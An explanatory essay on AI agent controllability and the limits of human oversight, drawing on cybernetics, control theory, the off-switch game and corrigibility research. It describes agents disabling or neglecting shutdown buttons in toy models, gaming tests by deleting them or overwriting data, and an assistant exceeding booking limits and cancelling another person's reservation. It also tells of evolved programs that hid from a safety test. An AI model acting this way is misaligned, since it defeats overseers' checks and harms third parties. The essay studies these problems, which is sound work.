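# AI capability, controllability and the limits of human supervision of many agents

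## What capability, controllability and oversight mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many actions, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, without a person approving each step. Its capability is the range and difficulty of the outcomes it can bring about. Its controllability is how reliably somebody can direct, correct or stop it in time. Engineers can increase an agent's capability without increasing its controllability, which causes much of the difficulty of supervising agents.

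Suppose a software company gives an agent the job of moving its billing records from an old database to a new one. A human developer would need a week. The agent needs one eight-hour day, in which it takes 2,000 actions, or about one every fourteen seconds. It reads files, edits code, runs tests and changes records in the live database. Its supervisor, a developer, needs thirty seconds to read and understand each action, so she gets through only 960 by the end of the day. If the agent makes an error two hours into the day, she reads about it more than two hours later, but a change to the live database takes effect within a second. Her stop button works, but she would learn of a bad change too late to prevent it. The migration may well succeed, but her supervision would have contributed little to that.

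Capability is easier to measure than controllability. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) describes capability as how well a system performs in the domains its designers meant it for. The paper measures this by plotting the system's chance of success against task difficulty and taking the area under the curve. Adding many tasks that the system has no chance of completing lowers its average score but doesn't change this area.

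*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines controllability as the property that lets an authorised human or other external agent, called the controller, intervene in a system's functioning. The system must show its state to the controller, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions. The billing agent formally meets both conditions, since it keeps a log and obeys the stop button. But the specification also recommends that each state of a system last long enough for people to run tests and operations on it, and the billing agent's states do not last that long.

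People use a system's controllability to oversee it, by observing its behaviour, judging it and intervening where needed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models this as a repeating process and treats "overseer" as a role that one person may hold alongside others. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic system and overrides its mistakes is both user and overseer. This dual role is common with agents because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, developers design them to ask their own users for approval. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes oversight more strictly, as a deliberate and explicitly assigned activity. Such approvals may not fit that description, since a user who clicks "allow" to get on with her work may never have agreed to oversee anything.

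"Loss of control" usually means something much worse than the billing example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the phrase for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a lower threshold, which is met when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. ISO/IEC's threshold is lower still. It defines a system as being in an "out of control state" whenever it is unsafe and cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, and a dropped connection can be enough. A system can therefore be out of control for a few seconds in the ISO/IEC sense without any loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it.

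### Reliability, alignment and containment

People often use "control" to mean reliability, alignment or containment. A reliable system succeeds at its task, an aligned system has the intended goals, and a contained system cannot reach certain things. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two and without being controllable.

An AI system can be reliable, aligned, contained or controllable without having any of the other three properties. A debt-collection agent is reliable if it meets its recovery target every week, even if it does so by sending threats its owners would never sanction, has open access to customers' accounts, and works in overnight batches that nobody can interrupt. An assistant is aligned if it has exactly the goals its user intends, even if it botches half its errands, holds the passwords to everything the user owns, and acts too fast for anyone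 to catch its mistakes. A program is contained if it runs on a sealed machine with no network connection, even if it pursues the wrong objective, does so badly, and has no display and no way to be interrupted before its time runs out. An agent is controllable if it displays each step before taking it, waits, and halts on command, even if it misreads its objective, fails most of its tasks, and has wide access to company systems.

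The literature uses these terms in overlapping ways. The forum post *Separating the “control problem” from the “alignment problem”* (2023) draws a two-by-two table in which one cell holds an aligned system with no kill switch or monitor and another holds a misaligned system with both. That distinction is useful, but the post counts restricted environments among the tools of control, so it treats containment as part of control. Keeping containment separate matters in practice because a sealed environment still restricts the system while the supervisor is asleep, whereas a stop button needs someone to press it.

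Burden and Hernández-Orallo use "control" in another sense, to mean an agent's control over its own behaviour. They compute it as the maximum possible entropy (roughly, unpredictability) of the states an agent visits, minus the entropy of the states it is expected to visit. In their toy grid world, an agent that walks straight to the goal has high control and one that wanders at random has very little. This is close to reliability, and it doesn't measure whether a person could call the agent back.

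### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give the most developed recent account of control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They start from people's goals and consider the machine later, and they criticize most writing on loss of control for never establishing what control is. Under their definition, people are in control if they can choose goals that are within plausible reach and would not come about anyway, and can then attain them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and nobody who plays the lottery honestly controls whether they win, because they cannot win reliably.

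They give four requirements, which their running example of a delivery company shows well enough.

1. **Goal-setting.** The company must be able to set goals and set new ones when the old ones fail. If snow closes a road, it has to send the goods another way or cancel.
2. **A working control loop.** The company's system must sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, over and over.
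3. **Requisite variety.** This term comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, and means having enough different responses to match the disturbances that arise.
4. **Goal alignment.** The drivers' goals must fit the company's where the two meet. A driver's wish to learn the guitar is irrelevant if he practises after work.

The loop is central to supervision, and each of its steps depends on the one before. A thermostat senses the temperature of a room, decides whether the room is too cold and, if so, switches on the heating. It then senses again, and the new reading includes the effect of the heating. In the billing example, the intervention step works because the button works, but sensing has failed because the supervisor is reading about a state of the database that no longer exists.

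The third requirement also covers speed. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks variety. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year lacks what Chin and colleagues call temporal variety, however powerful its heater. They also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in operation. A heating system that its installer has configured never to run at full power has more "intrinsic" than "effective" variety, and only effective variety counts. The same would apply to a supervisor who is formally free to stop an agent but whose manager complains about every delay.

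The requirements can conflict. Rules that keep a subordinate's goals in line often limit how the subordinate can respond to the unexpected. For example, a company that dictated every turn its drivers made would get obedience but lose their ability to find a way around an accident.

The paper also expresses this idea as a function. Let *f(g, s)* take a goal *g* and a system *s* for pursuing it, and return "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. Somebody is in control of *g* if they have available a system *s* for which *f(g, s)* = yes. So a person can be in control of one goal and not of another, even if the second is a sub-goal of the first. For example, the software company may be in control of its billing, thanks to good backups and a monthly reconciliation, while the developer is not in control of the agent that is rewriting it. People can also lose control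 without any AI system gaining it, as when a court is swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and loses control of its work.

I think the framework works better as a checklist than as a measure. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", so two people can apply the definition to the same case and disagree. They also concede that the four requirements overlap.

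### Controllable by whom, at what level and how quickly

Control in this account always depends on who has it and at what level. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without controlling any particular sheep. In the billing example, the finance director can cancel the whole migration but could not correct a line of code, so she can control the agent at one level of detail but not at another. ISO/IEC's specification also depends on who is observing, since it calls only for "qualified stakeholders" to be able to observe a system's states. The finance director may be unable to understand a log that an engineer reads easily.

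Time is the remaining variable, and a little arithmetic makes it exact. Say a supervisor needs *a* seconds to notice a problem, *b* to decide what to do and *c* to act, and the harm becomes irreversible *T* seconds after the first visible sign. She can prevent it only if

*a* + *b* + *c* < *T*.

For the developer with her backlog, *a* alone is several hours and *T* is one second. Now suppose the company holds every deletion for ten minutes and alerts a database administrator, who needs ninety seconds to read the alert, decide and cancel. For him, *T* is 600 seconds and the sum is 90 seconds. The deletions are therefore controllable for him but not for her, although the agent has the same model and skill in both cases. Meeting the inequality doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because he may cancel the wrong deletion.

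### Wiener's two time scales

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised the worry about timing in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the view that a machine can only do what people have put into it and that people can therefore correct it at any time. His evidence was modest. He cited checkers programs that adjusted their own strategy using records of past games and could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play.

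His argument about speed assumes even less. A machine can escape its operators' control without being more intelligent than they are if it finishes before they understand what it is doing. Their criticism is then correct but too late to help, just as a driver who sees a wall and brakes may already have hit it by the time the brakes take effect.

Wiener also saw that a working off-switch is not enough for control, because human action depends on feedback. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. The same paper describes a bottle factory whose owner sets it to maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Machinery that slow would be easy to stop, but the owner learns too late that he needs to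 stop it.

Wiener concluded from this that if people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The less controllable a machine is, the more people have to rely on its alignment. Wiener did not offer a method for making sure that the purpose is the right one.

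### Approving, watching and auditing

A supervisor can step in before an agent acts, while it acts or afterwards. Writers on oversight usually call the first arrangement "in the loop" and the second "on the loop". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* adopts the researchers Baum and Laux's idea that these two differ in kind. A person in the loop is constitutive, because the process produces nothing without her, while a person on the loop is corrective, because she stands outside a process that by default runs without her.

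Approving each action gives the strongest control but takes the most time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this impossible by construction for an agent that plans and acts across a long task, which seems too strong. In the billing example, 2,000 approvals at thirty seconds each take 16 hours and 40 minutes. With the agent's eight hours added, the total is still less than the developer's forty-hour week. But the company loses most of the speed it gained by using the agent, and the same work warns that people who must approve so many actions end up rubber-stamping them.

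A supervisor can watch agents and intervene when necessary without slowing them down, but she needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones and enough time to intervene before an action becomes irreversible. Without that time, the arrangement may look like oversight but fall short of it. When an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange notification rather than control.

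Auditing an agent's actions after a run can change the next run, through new instructions or narrower permissions, but not the actions being audited. It is therefore a control loop with a long delay between corrections. It scales well but finds individual harms late. It also requires a record of what the agent did, and a record of the agent's predictions is not a substitute.

Real systems mix these modes of oversight. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for governing robots, includes prior approval, interruption at any time and review afterwards, as well as approval only for high-risk situations and direct takeover by a human. Some writers add oversight before deployment. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the in-the-loop and on-the-loop models were developed around systems with identifiable points for a person to step in, and describes a shift towards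 a mode that is neither real-time monitoring nor periodic audit. One version is guardrails fixed in advance, which is largely containment in the terms used here.

For the billing agent, a sensible mixture might be to require approval for changes to the live database, send an alert when tests fail and audit everything else. If 40 of the 2,000 actions touch live records, approving them takes the developer twenty minutes. How well this works depends on the rule that picks out those 40, which somebody has to write before the agent starts.

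## Why a more capable system need not be easier to control

Suppose the software company replaces its billing agent with a more capable one. The old agent could chain three actions before it lost track of its task. Each action could be one of ten types, so it had 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible sequences. The new agent can chain four actions, so it has 10,000. Its supervisor still has the same screen, stop button and thirty seconds per action.

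The argument that capability can grow without controllability has three steps.

1. A more capable agent can bring about more outcomes, including more harmful ones.
2. To control it, someone has to observe what it is doing across that larger set, judge whether it is acceptable, and intervene if it isn't.
3. A gain in the agent's capability does not by itself improve anybody's ability to observe, judge or intervene.

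It follows only that extra controllability needs a source, such as better logs, a faster supervisor or an agent designed to accept correction. Controllability may still rise with capability if developers work on both. Most of the disagreement is about the third step, because a more capable agent may also follow instructions better and explain itself more clearly.

A supervisor can lose the ability to judge an agent's work without noticing. Chin and colleagues draw on a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby that a good regulator needs a model of whatever it regulates. If a new billing agent starts using a database technique its supervisor has never learned, her model of the agent gets worse, even though she is as competent as before.

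### Ashby's law of requisite variety

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) quantifies how much a regulator can achieve, using a game played on a table. A disturber picks a row, a regulator sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. If the disturber is an AI agent and the regulator is its supervisor, the rows are the situations the agent can create and the columns are the supervisor's possible responses. Ashby assumes at first that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the supervisor always responds in the same way, different situations lead to different outcomes.

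Say the table has *r* rows and *c* columns. The supervisor picks one cell in every row, which makes *r* cells spread over *c* columns, so at least one column must contain *r*/*c* of them or more. The cells within a column all hold different outcomes. Therefore

number of outcomes ≥ *r* / *c*.

With 1,000 situations and 10 responses, even a perfect supervisor cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below 100. If the situations increase to 10,000, that minimum rises to 1,000, and she would need 100 responses to bring it back to 100. Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction, so the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the situations minus the variety of the responses.

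The law does not depend on experiment, as Ashby points out, so nobody can overturn it by inventing a better machine. For the same reason, it cannot be used to establish whether a real case fits the table. It also concerns only the number of outcomes, not how good they are. If the 1,000 remaining outcomes differ only in the order in which the agent moved the records, the supervisor may be happy with all of them.

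Ashby also read the law as a limit on communication, since a regulator can't do more than its channel of information allows. One of his exercises concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the ten million that complete regulation would take. More information about the enemy wouldn't be enough, because he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. A supervisor with ten agents is in a similar position, except that she can safely ignore much of the detail.

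She can also reduce the number of responses she needs. A reference page on cybernetics, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, subtracts another term from the bound to account for buffering, the passive reduction of variety. Thick walls, for example, keep a room's temperature steadier before the thermostat does anything. If the company blocks eight of the new billing agent's ten types of action, the agent has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible sequences left instead of 10,000. Delegation also helps. Chin and colleagues note that a delivery company steers its drivers with constraints and bonuses, without directly manipulating them at every moment. The drivers then supply most of the responses themselves.

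### Why the law does not rule out stopping

A working stop button violates Ashby's assumption. Pressing it stops the billing agent whatever the agent is doing, so the button's column in the table has the same entry, "agent stopped", in all 10,000 rows. A supervisor who always presses it gets only one outcome, which is below the original bound of 1,000 for 10 responses.

Ashby covers such cases with a weaker version of the law. If each outcome appears *k* times within a column, the bound falls to *r*/(*kc*). With *r* = 10,000 situations, *c* = 10 responses and *k* = 50, the minimum is 20 outcomes. If every outcome in a column is the same, the bound drops to one or less, which is no constraint. The law therefore doesn't prove that a sufficiently capable system is impossible to stop.

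Stopping an agent counts as a single outcome only when described coarsely. The supervisor may see only "Agent stopped", but halting a database migration halfway may leave the database in any of thousands of half-finished states, some of which could be worse than the result of letting the agent finish.

A supervisor who always presses the stop button gets no work out of the agent, so she must recognise when to press it. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 situations are fine and 100 are not. Two responses, "continue" and "stop", are enough to avoid harm, but only if she can identify the 100. If she wants to repair the bad situations and carry on, she may need a different repair for each. Ashby's law therefore limits people's ability to steer a system much more than their ability to stop it.

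### Kalman's test for controllability and observability

Control engineers use "controllability" in a narrower sense. A system is controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs can bring it to any other state in a finite time. Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-American engineer, gave an exact test for linear systems, in which the next state *x* is a fixed matrix *A* times the current state plus a fixed matrix *B* times the input *u*:

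next *x* = *Ax* + *Bu*.

For a system with *n* state variables, the test places *B*, *AB*, and so on up to *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B* side by side in one matrix. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank *n*, meaning that *n* of its columns are linearly independent.

Suppose the billing agent has sent out some wrong invoices, and customers' own systems keep copying them, so that their number grows by 10% a day. Let *x*₁ be the hours a day the agent spends on corrections and *x*₂ the number of wrong invoices in circulation. The supervisor's input *u* changes the hours. If customers' systems don't accept corrections, then

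next *x*₁ = *x*₁ + *u*
next *x*₂ = 1.1 *x*₂.

Here *B* and *AB* are both the column (1, 0), so the rank is 1 when it needs to be 2, and no input ever reaches the invoices. Making the input 100 times stronger doesn't help, because both columns become (100, 0) and the rank is still 1.

A connection does help. If customers' systems start accepting corrections, the second equation becomes

next *x*₂ = 1.1 *x*₂ − *x*₁.

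Now *AB* is (1, −1) and the rank is 2, so two days of inputs can bring both quantities to any values in the model, which ignores practical limits such as the number of hours in a day. The agent is no better at correcting invoices than before, but its corrections now get through.

Observability is the counterpart of controllability. A system is observable if someone who knows its inputs can work out its state from its outputs over time. Suppose the supervisor's dashboard shows only the hours spent on corrections. Even in the connected system, the hours carry no information about the invoices, so the system is controllable but not observable. If her initial estimate of the number of wrong invoices is off by ten, it will be off by about 26 after ten days. If the dashboard showed the number of wrong invoices instead, she could work out both that number and the hours from two days of readings.

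An unreachable state isn't always dangerous. If the number of wrong invoices shrank by 10% a day on its own, it would fall towards zero even though no input could affect it. Engineers call a system stabilisable if all its unreachable states die away like this.

### How far the technical sense carries over to AI

Kalman's rank test does not apply to a language model, which is nonlinear and has no known *A* and *B*. But researchers have borrowed the idea of reachability, which describes the outputs a user can get from a system with the available inputs.

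*Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a language model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model produce it almost surely within a limited number of steps. The paper notes that a well-trained model can produce any meaningful sentence with some probability above zero, so the more useful question is what a user can reliably obtain in, for example, a working day. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) tested control over single tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Prompts of ten tokens or fewer could make a model produce the correct next token of a Wikipedia text over 97% of the time, and any of the 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time.

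*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole conversation as a control system. The state is what the model has just produced, the input is the user's next prompt, and a readout function measures a property of the model's output, such as its length or formality. The reachable set contains every measurement that some series of prompts can produce from a given starting state. The model is controllable on a set of measurements if every measurement in that set is reachable from every starting state.

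Nobody can try every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the reachable set by sampling. They divide the possible measurements into *N* bins and ignore any bin that the sampled prompts would hit with probability below *p*. To find all the other bins with confidence 1 − δ, they need *m* samples, where

*m* ≥ max(*N*, ln(δ/*N*) / ln(1 − *p*)).

With ten bins, *p* = 5% and 95% confidence, 104 samples are enough. Lowering *p* to 0.1% raises the number to about 5,300. The guarantee is useful because it needs no knowledge of the model's internals. But it depends on how the tester chooses prompts, and it requires many more samples for the rare outcomes that matter most for safety. The experiments, on text and image models, showed controllability to be "surprisingly fragile" even on simple tasks.

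This technical sense is too weak for oversight in one way, because it requires only that a suitable input exist, whereas a supervisor has to find that input before the harm becomes irreversible. It is too strong in another, because she only needs to keep the billing agent out of bad states, not to be able to move it into every possible state. Controllability in this sense may even be undesirable. If any user could make a chatbot produce any output, it would be highly controllable for users, including those who want instructions for a crime, and therefore hard for its developer to control.

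### The off-switch game

Ashby's regulator and Kalman's inputs act on systems that don't interfere with the controls. A capable agent might interfere with them, because shutting it down usually prevents it from finishing its task.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models this problem as a game between a robot and a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's payoff is defined as the human's payoff, but the robot is unsure whether the human would gain or lose from the action.

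Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.1 to its being worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it switches itself off, the payoff is 0. If it waits, and the human always chooses correctly, the human permits the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so the expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The robot therefore does best by letting the human decide whether to switch it off, and it doesn't need to be programmed to obey.

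Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth

9(1 − *e*) − 2*e* = 9 − 11*e*.

This exceeds 7 only while *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. Above that, a robot whose only goal is the human's welfare does better by ignoring the human. Waiting also takes up the human's time. At a 5% error rate, waiting is worth 8.45, which is 1.45 more than acting, so acting is better if the human's time is worth more than 1.45.

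The robot's capability also affects the threshold. Suppose a better robot judges actions more accurately before proposing them, and is 99% sure that this one is good. Acting is now worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, where *e* is the human's error rate, so deferring is better only if the human errs less than 2% of the time. In this model, the better the robot's judgement, the less it gains from asking. That may be reasonable if its judgement really is better, since people routinely let experts work without checking every step.

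But the robot may be overconfident. Suppose it is 99% sure when the true probability is still 90%, and the human errs 5% of the time. By the robot's estimate, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting about 9.4, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 7 and waiting 8.45. The human's check would have been valuable because the robot was overconfident, a possibility its calculation leaves out.

The game also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human's interests. A robot that is certain of its own fixed objective has nothing to learn from the human's decision and no reason to wait for it. So the game gives a reason why an aligned but uncertain system would accept a stop button, but it is much less helpful for a misaligned one.

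### What corrigibility adds

Corrigibility covers some of the cases where the off-switch game fails. Burden and Hernández-Orallo describe it as ensuring that a system lets its designers alter it. The usual source is *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, who wanted an agent that cooperates with correction even when its own objective gives it a reason to resist. Such an agent shuts down when told to and doesn't deceive or manipulate the people in charge of it. It also keeps the shutdown mechanism working, or at least reports that the mechanism is broken, and makes sure that any agents it creates are corrigible too.

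The robot in the off-switch game waits for the human's choice only as long as it expects that choice to improve the result. A corrigible agent, by contrast, accepts correction even when it estimates that its supervisor is making a mistake.

It is hard to write an objective that makes an agent allow people to shut it down. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and none if somebody shuts it down first, which has a 30% chance of happening. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, its expected score is 7. If it can disable the button by giving up 1 point, its expected score is 9, so it disables the button.

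Soares and colleagues considered compensating the agent for being shut down. If the agent gets 10 points whether or not it is shut down, it has no reason to spend a point disabling the shutdown button. But if the button wears out unless the agent spends a point on maintenance, the agent gets 9 points for maintaining it and 10 for neglecting it, so it lets the button break. The designer can't fix this by offering more, because an agent that gets 12 points for a shutdown has a reason to provoke one. Soares and colleagues left the problem open.

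A corrigible agent isn't necessarily controllable. The billing agent never resists its stop button, which would satisfy much of the definition of corrigibility, but the company still has to give the agent's supervisor the information and time to use the button.

### Claims that control is impossible

Some researchers go further and argue that people can never control a sufficiently advanced AI. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases this argument on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run for ever.

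No harm checker can decide for every program whether running it would hurt people. To see why, take any harmless program *P* and write a new one that runs *P* and then, if *P* ever finishes, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when *P* halts, so a perfect harm checker could solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must give a correct answer about every possible program. A company needs an answer only about the program it wants to run, and it can choose one that is easy to check. Many programs are, such as one that adds two numbers, prints the result and halts. A checker may also answer "don't know", and the company can run only the programs that the checker has proved safe. The company would then reject some harmless programs, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

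Real computers have finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle, as people often point out in reply to the proof. This is of no practical use, because a memory of just 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than anybody could check.

Control is still difficult because nobody has a formal definition of harm that a checker could apply, and a checker strict enough to be reliable might reject every useful AI system. These problems are serious, but better engineering may solve them, and the halting problem does not rule that out.

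Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. He illustrates several kinds of control with a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest area. Under delegated control, it decides what is good for the passenger without waiting to be told. The car becomes more useful as it takes over more of the judgement, but the passenger decides less.

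That trade-off seems real, and it supports the view that people should say which kind of control they want. His logical argument is less convincing. He imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" Whether the AI obeys or not, it disobeys, so complete obedience is impossible. This rules out control only if control means carrying out every order anyone could give. A taxi driver couldn't obey that order either, but passengers can still tell the driver where to take them.

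Unpredictability is a better reason for pessimism. Burden and Hernández-Orallo note that people cannot completely predict what an agent will do in a domain where it is more capable than they are, because if they could, they would be equally capable there. They add that as a system becomes more capable, it is harder to identify the states it might pass through and the side effects it might have. Still, control doesn't always require prediction. A weak chess player who can't predict a chess program's next move can still predict that it will beat her, and she can switch off the computer. Control is harder when the agent's moves have effects outside the game.

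### The case that AI will be easy to control

There are good reasons to believe the opposing view, that AI systems will be easier to control than people and will become easier to control as they improve.

First, capable models understand instructions better. A conventional program does exactly what its code specifies, so the programmer must foresee every case. If a developer tells a capable model to "tidy up the old records but leave anything the auditors might need", the model can use ordinary knowledge about auditors that nobody wrote down for it. An agent without that knowledge might delete records the auditors need while following the instruction as well as it could. In cases like this, capability supplies part of what the supervisor needs, which counts directly against the third step of the argument.

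Developers also have far more influence over a model than an employer has over an employee. They choose its training data and decide which behaviour to reward. They control everything it reads, and can try hundreds of prompts on it without it remembering any. They can inspect and alter its internal activity while it runs. After an experiment, they can restore the model to exactly its earlier state and change one thing at a time, which no psychologist can do with a person. A successful correction also applies to every copy, so developers can afford methods that would be too expensive for directing one employee.

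Defenders of this view argue that a jailbroken model, one that has been prompted into ignoring its developer's restrictions, is still under control, but the user's control instead of the developer's. This is a fair point, but if a customer can talk a company's billing agent into granting refunds, the company has lost control of its refunds.

The commercial argument is that products sell only if customers can direct them. One proposal is to make this precise by measuring an AI system's effectiveness. A system is at least as effective as another if a person can do everything with it that they could do with the other, in the same time or less. It is strictly more effective if they can also do at least one thing faster. Testers could measure this by giving people different systems and a set of tasks to complete within a time limit.

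When an AI does all the hard work, its effectiveness depends on its intelligence, meaning its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and its controllability, meaning how well a person can convey her goals to it. If she could convey them perfectly, the system's effectiveness would equal its intelligence, so any shortfall measures how badly she can convey them. A highly intelligent system that nobody can direct is useless, which gives developers a commercial reason to improve both. Intelligence and controllability are harder to separate when the person does part of the work herself and the result depends on her skill. A specialist may accomplish a great deal with a system that a beginner can't use at all.

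Developers have a strong commercial incentive to prevent failures that customers notice, but a much weaker one to prevent rare failures. Suppose 500 customers each give an agent 20 tasks a day, and it goes seriously out of control on one task in 100,000. Across all 10,000 daily tasks, a serious failure happens about every ten days. But an average customer would go nearly fourteen years between failures, and would reasonably regard the agent as obedient during that time. The developer might notice the pattern if it collects reports, and an outside regulator might too, but the customers' own experience gives them little reason to pay for a safer agent.

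Retraining has a similar limit, because developers have to know that a behaviour is wrong before they can train it away. Like an audit, it also comes too late to help in the run where the mistake happened. The argument that more capable systems are easier to control is therefore strongest for mistakes that are visible, frequent and reversible, as most mistakes people make with software probably are.

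Burden and Hernández-Orallo measure generality, capability and control separately, without assuming how they are related. They use "control" to mean the consistency of the agent's own behaviour. In their toy grid world, control often rises with capability, but an agent can also be highly capable with low control, or the reverse. They define generality as how sharply an agent's success rate drops once tasks become too difficult for it. For example, one agent might complete every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, while another completes half the tasks at each difficulty up to 10. Both have the same capability on their measure, since the area under each curve of success rate against difficulty is 5. But a supervisor needs to check only the hard tasks for the first agent, and every task for the second.

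## How persistent optimisation finds strategies nobody planned

A supervisor can check the tasks she expects an agent to get wrong, but the agent may succeed at a task by a route she never thought to check. This becomes more likely under persistent optimisation, in which a system keeps looking for ways to reach its objective after earlier attempts fail or someone blocks them.

Suppose the software company tells its billing agent to make all 200 reconciliation tests pass. Each test compares a customer's total in the new database with the total in the old one. The company wants correct bills, and it uses the number of passing tests as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal. The agent then works in a loop.

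1. It generates an option, such as rewriting the code that converts currencies.
2. It runs the tests and counts how many pass.
3. If the count has gone up, it keeps the change and builds on it.
4. If the change fails, or the agent's permissions block it, it generates another option.

Nothing in this loop checks whether the company would approve of how the agent passes the tests. The agent could delete them, or raise the permitted difference from one cent to a thousand dollars. A careful developer blocks both in advance, but she may not think to stop the agent from overwriting the old database with figures from the new one, which would make every total match. The agent can still find strategies like this because its search includes anything her rules don't block.

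Liming Zhu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a real case in which a user asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant found that the booking software did not enforce its displayed limits, and booked further ahead than allowed. When the user asked to move up a waiting list, the assistant cancelled another person's reservation. Zhu observes that such a strategy is hard to anticipate but easy to recognise once it appears in a written plan. Someone with time to read an agent's plan before it acts can therefore catch strategies that no rule covers.

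### Getting round a block without any foresight

Searches found strategies nobody planned long before language models existed. In digital evolution, programs copy themselves with random changes, and the copies that do best multiply. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of the results.

Charles Ofria describes trying to stop his digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The organisms had evolved not to replicate when they received the test environment's fixed inputs, so they passed the test.

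Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by replacing the separate test used in his first two attempts with measurements in the normal environment. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent during the run and removed any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

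An account similar to that of the overwritten database involves GenProg, a program that used evolution to repair faulty software. GenProg scored each candidate by how closely its output matched a set of target files. One candidate deleted the target files, which gave it and every other candidate a perfect score.

These programs had no awareness of being tested, so a search can get around a block without any intent. The stories do not show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising anecdotes and published 32 of the best. A language model also differs from blind mutation because its training makes sensible options much more likely than strange ones. A strange option is therefore less likely on each try, but an agent may make a great many tries.

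### The arithmetic of repetition

Say each try has a probability *p* of hitting on a particular unplanned strategy. The chance of missing it *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each try has a probability *p* of 1 in 10,000 of finding the strategy, an agent that makes 100 tries has about a 1% chance of finding it. If 1,000 agents make 100 tries each, the chance that at least one of them finds it is more than 99.99%.

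The formula also shows how much a partial block achieves. Suppose developers closed most of the ways to carry out the strategy, reducing *p* from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. A single agent's chance would fall from 9.5% to 1%, but the combined chance for the 1,000 agents would stay above 99.99%. To reduce the combined chance to 1%, the developers would have to reduce *p* to about 1 in 10 million.

This assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. Tries by copies of one model are not independent if the copies tend to try the same things. In the extreme case, where all 1,000 agents make the same 100 tries, the chance that any of them succeeds is still only 1%, but if one succeeds they all do.

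Uncertainty about *p* also matters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the strategy is impossible and a 10% chance that it works once in 1,000 tries. The average is still 1 in 10,000, and 100 tries still give about a 1% chance of at least one success. But 100,000 tries now give 10% instead of 99.99%, because extra tries do not help if the strategy is impossible. A small test cannot distinguish this case from one where *p* is simply 1 in 10,000.

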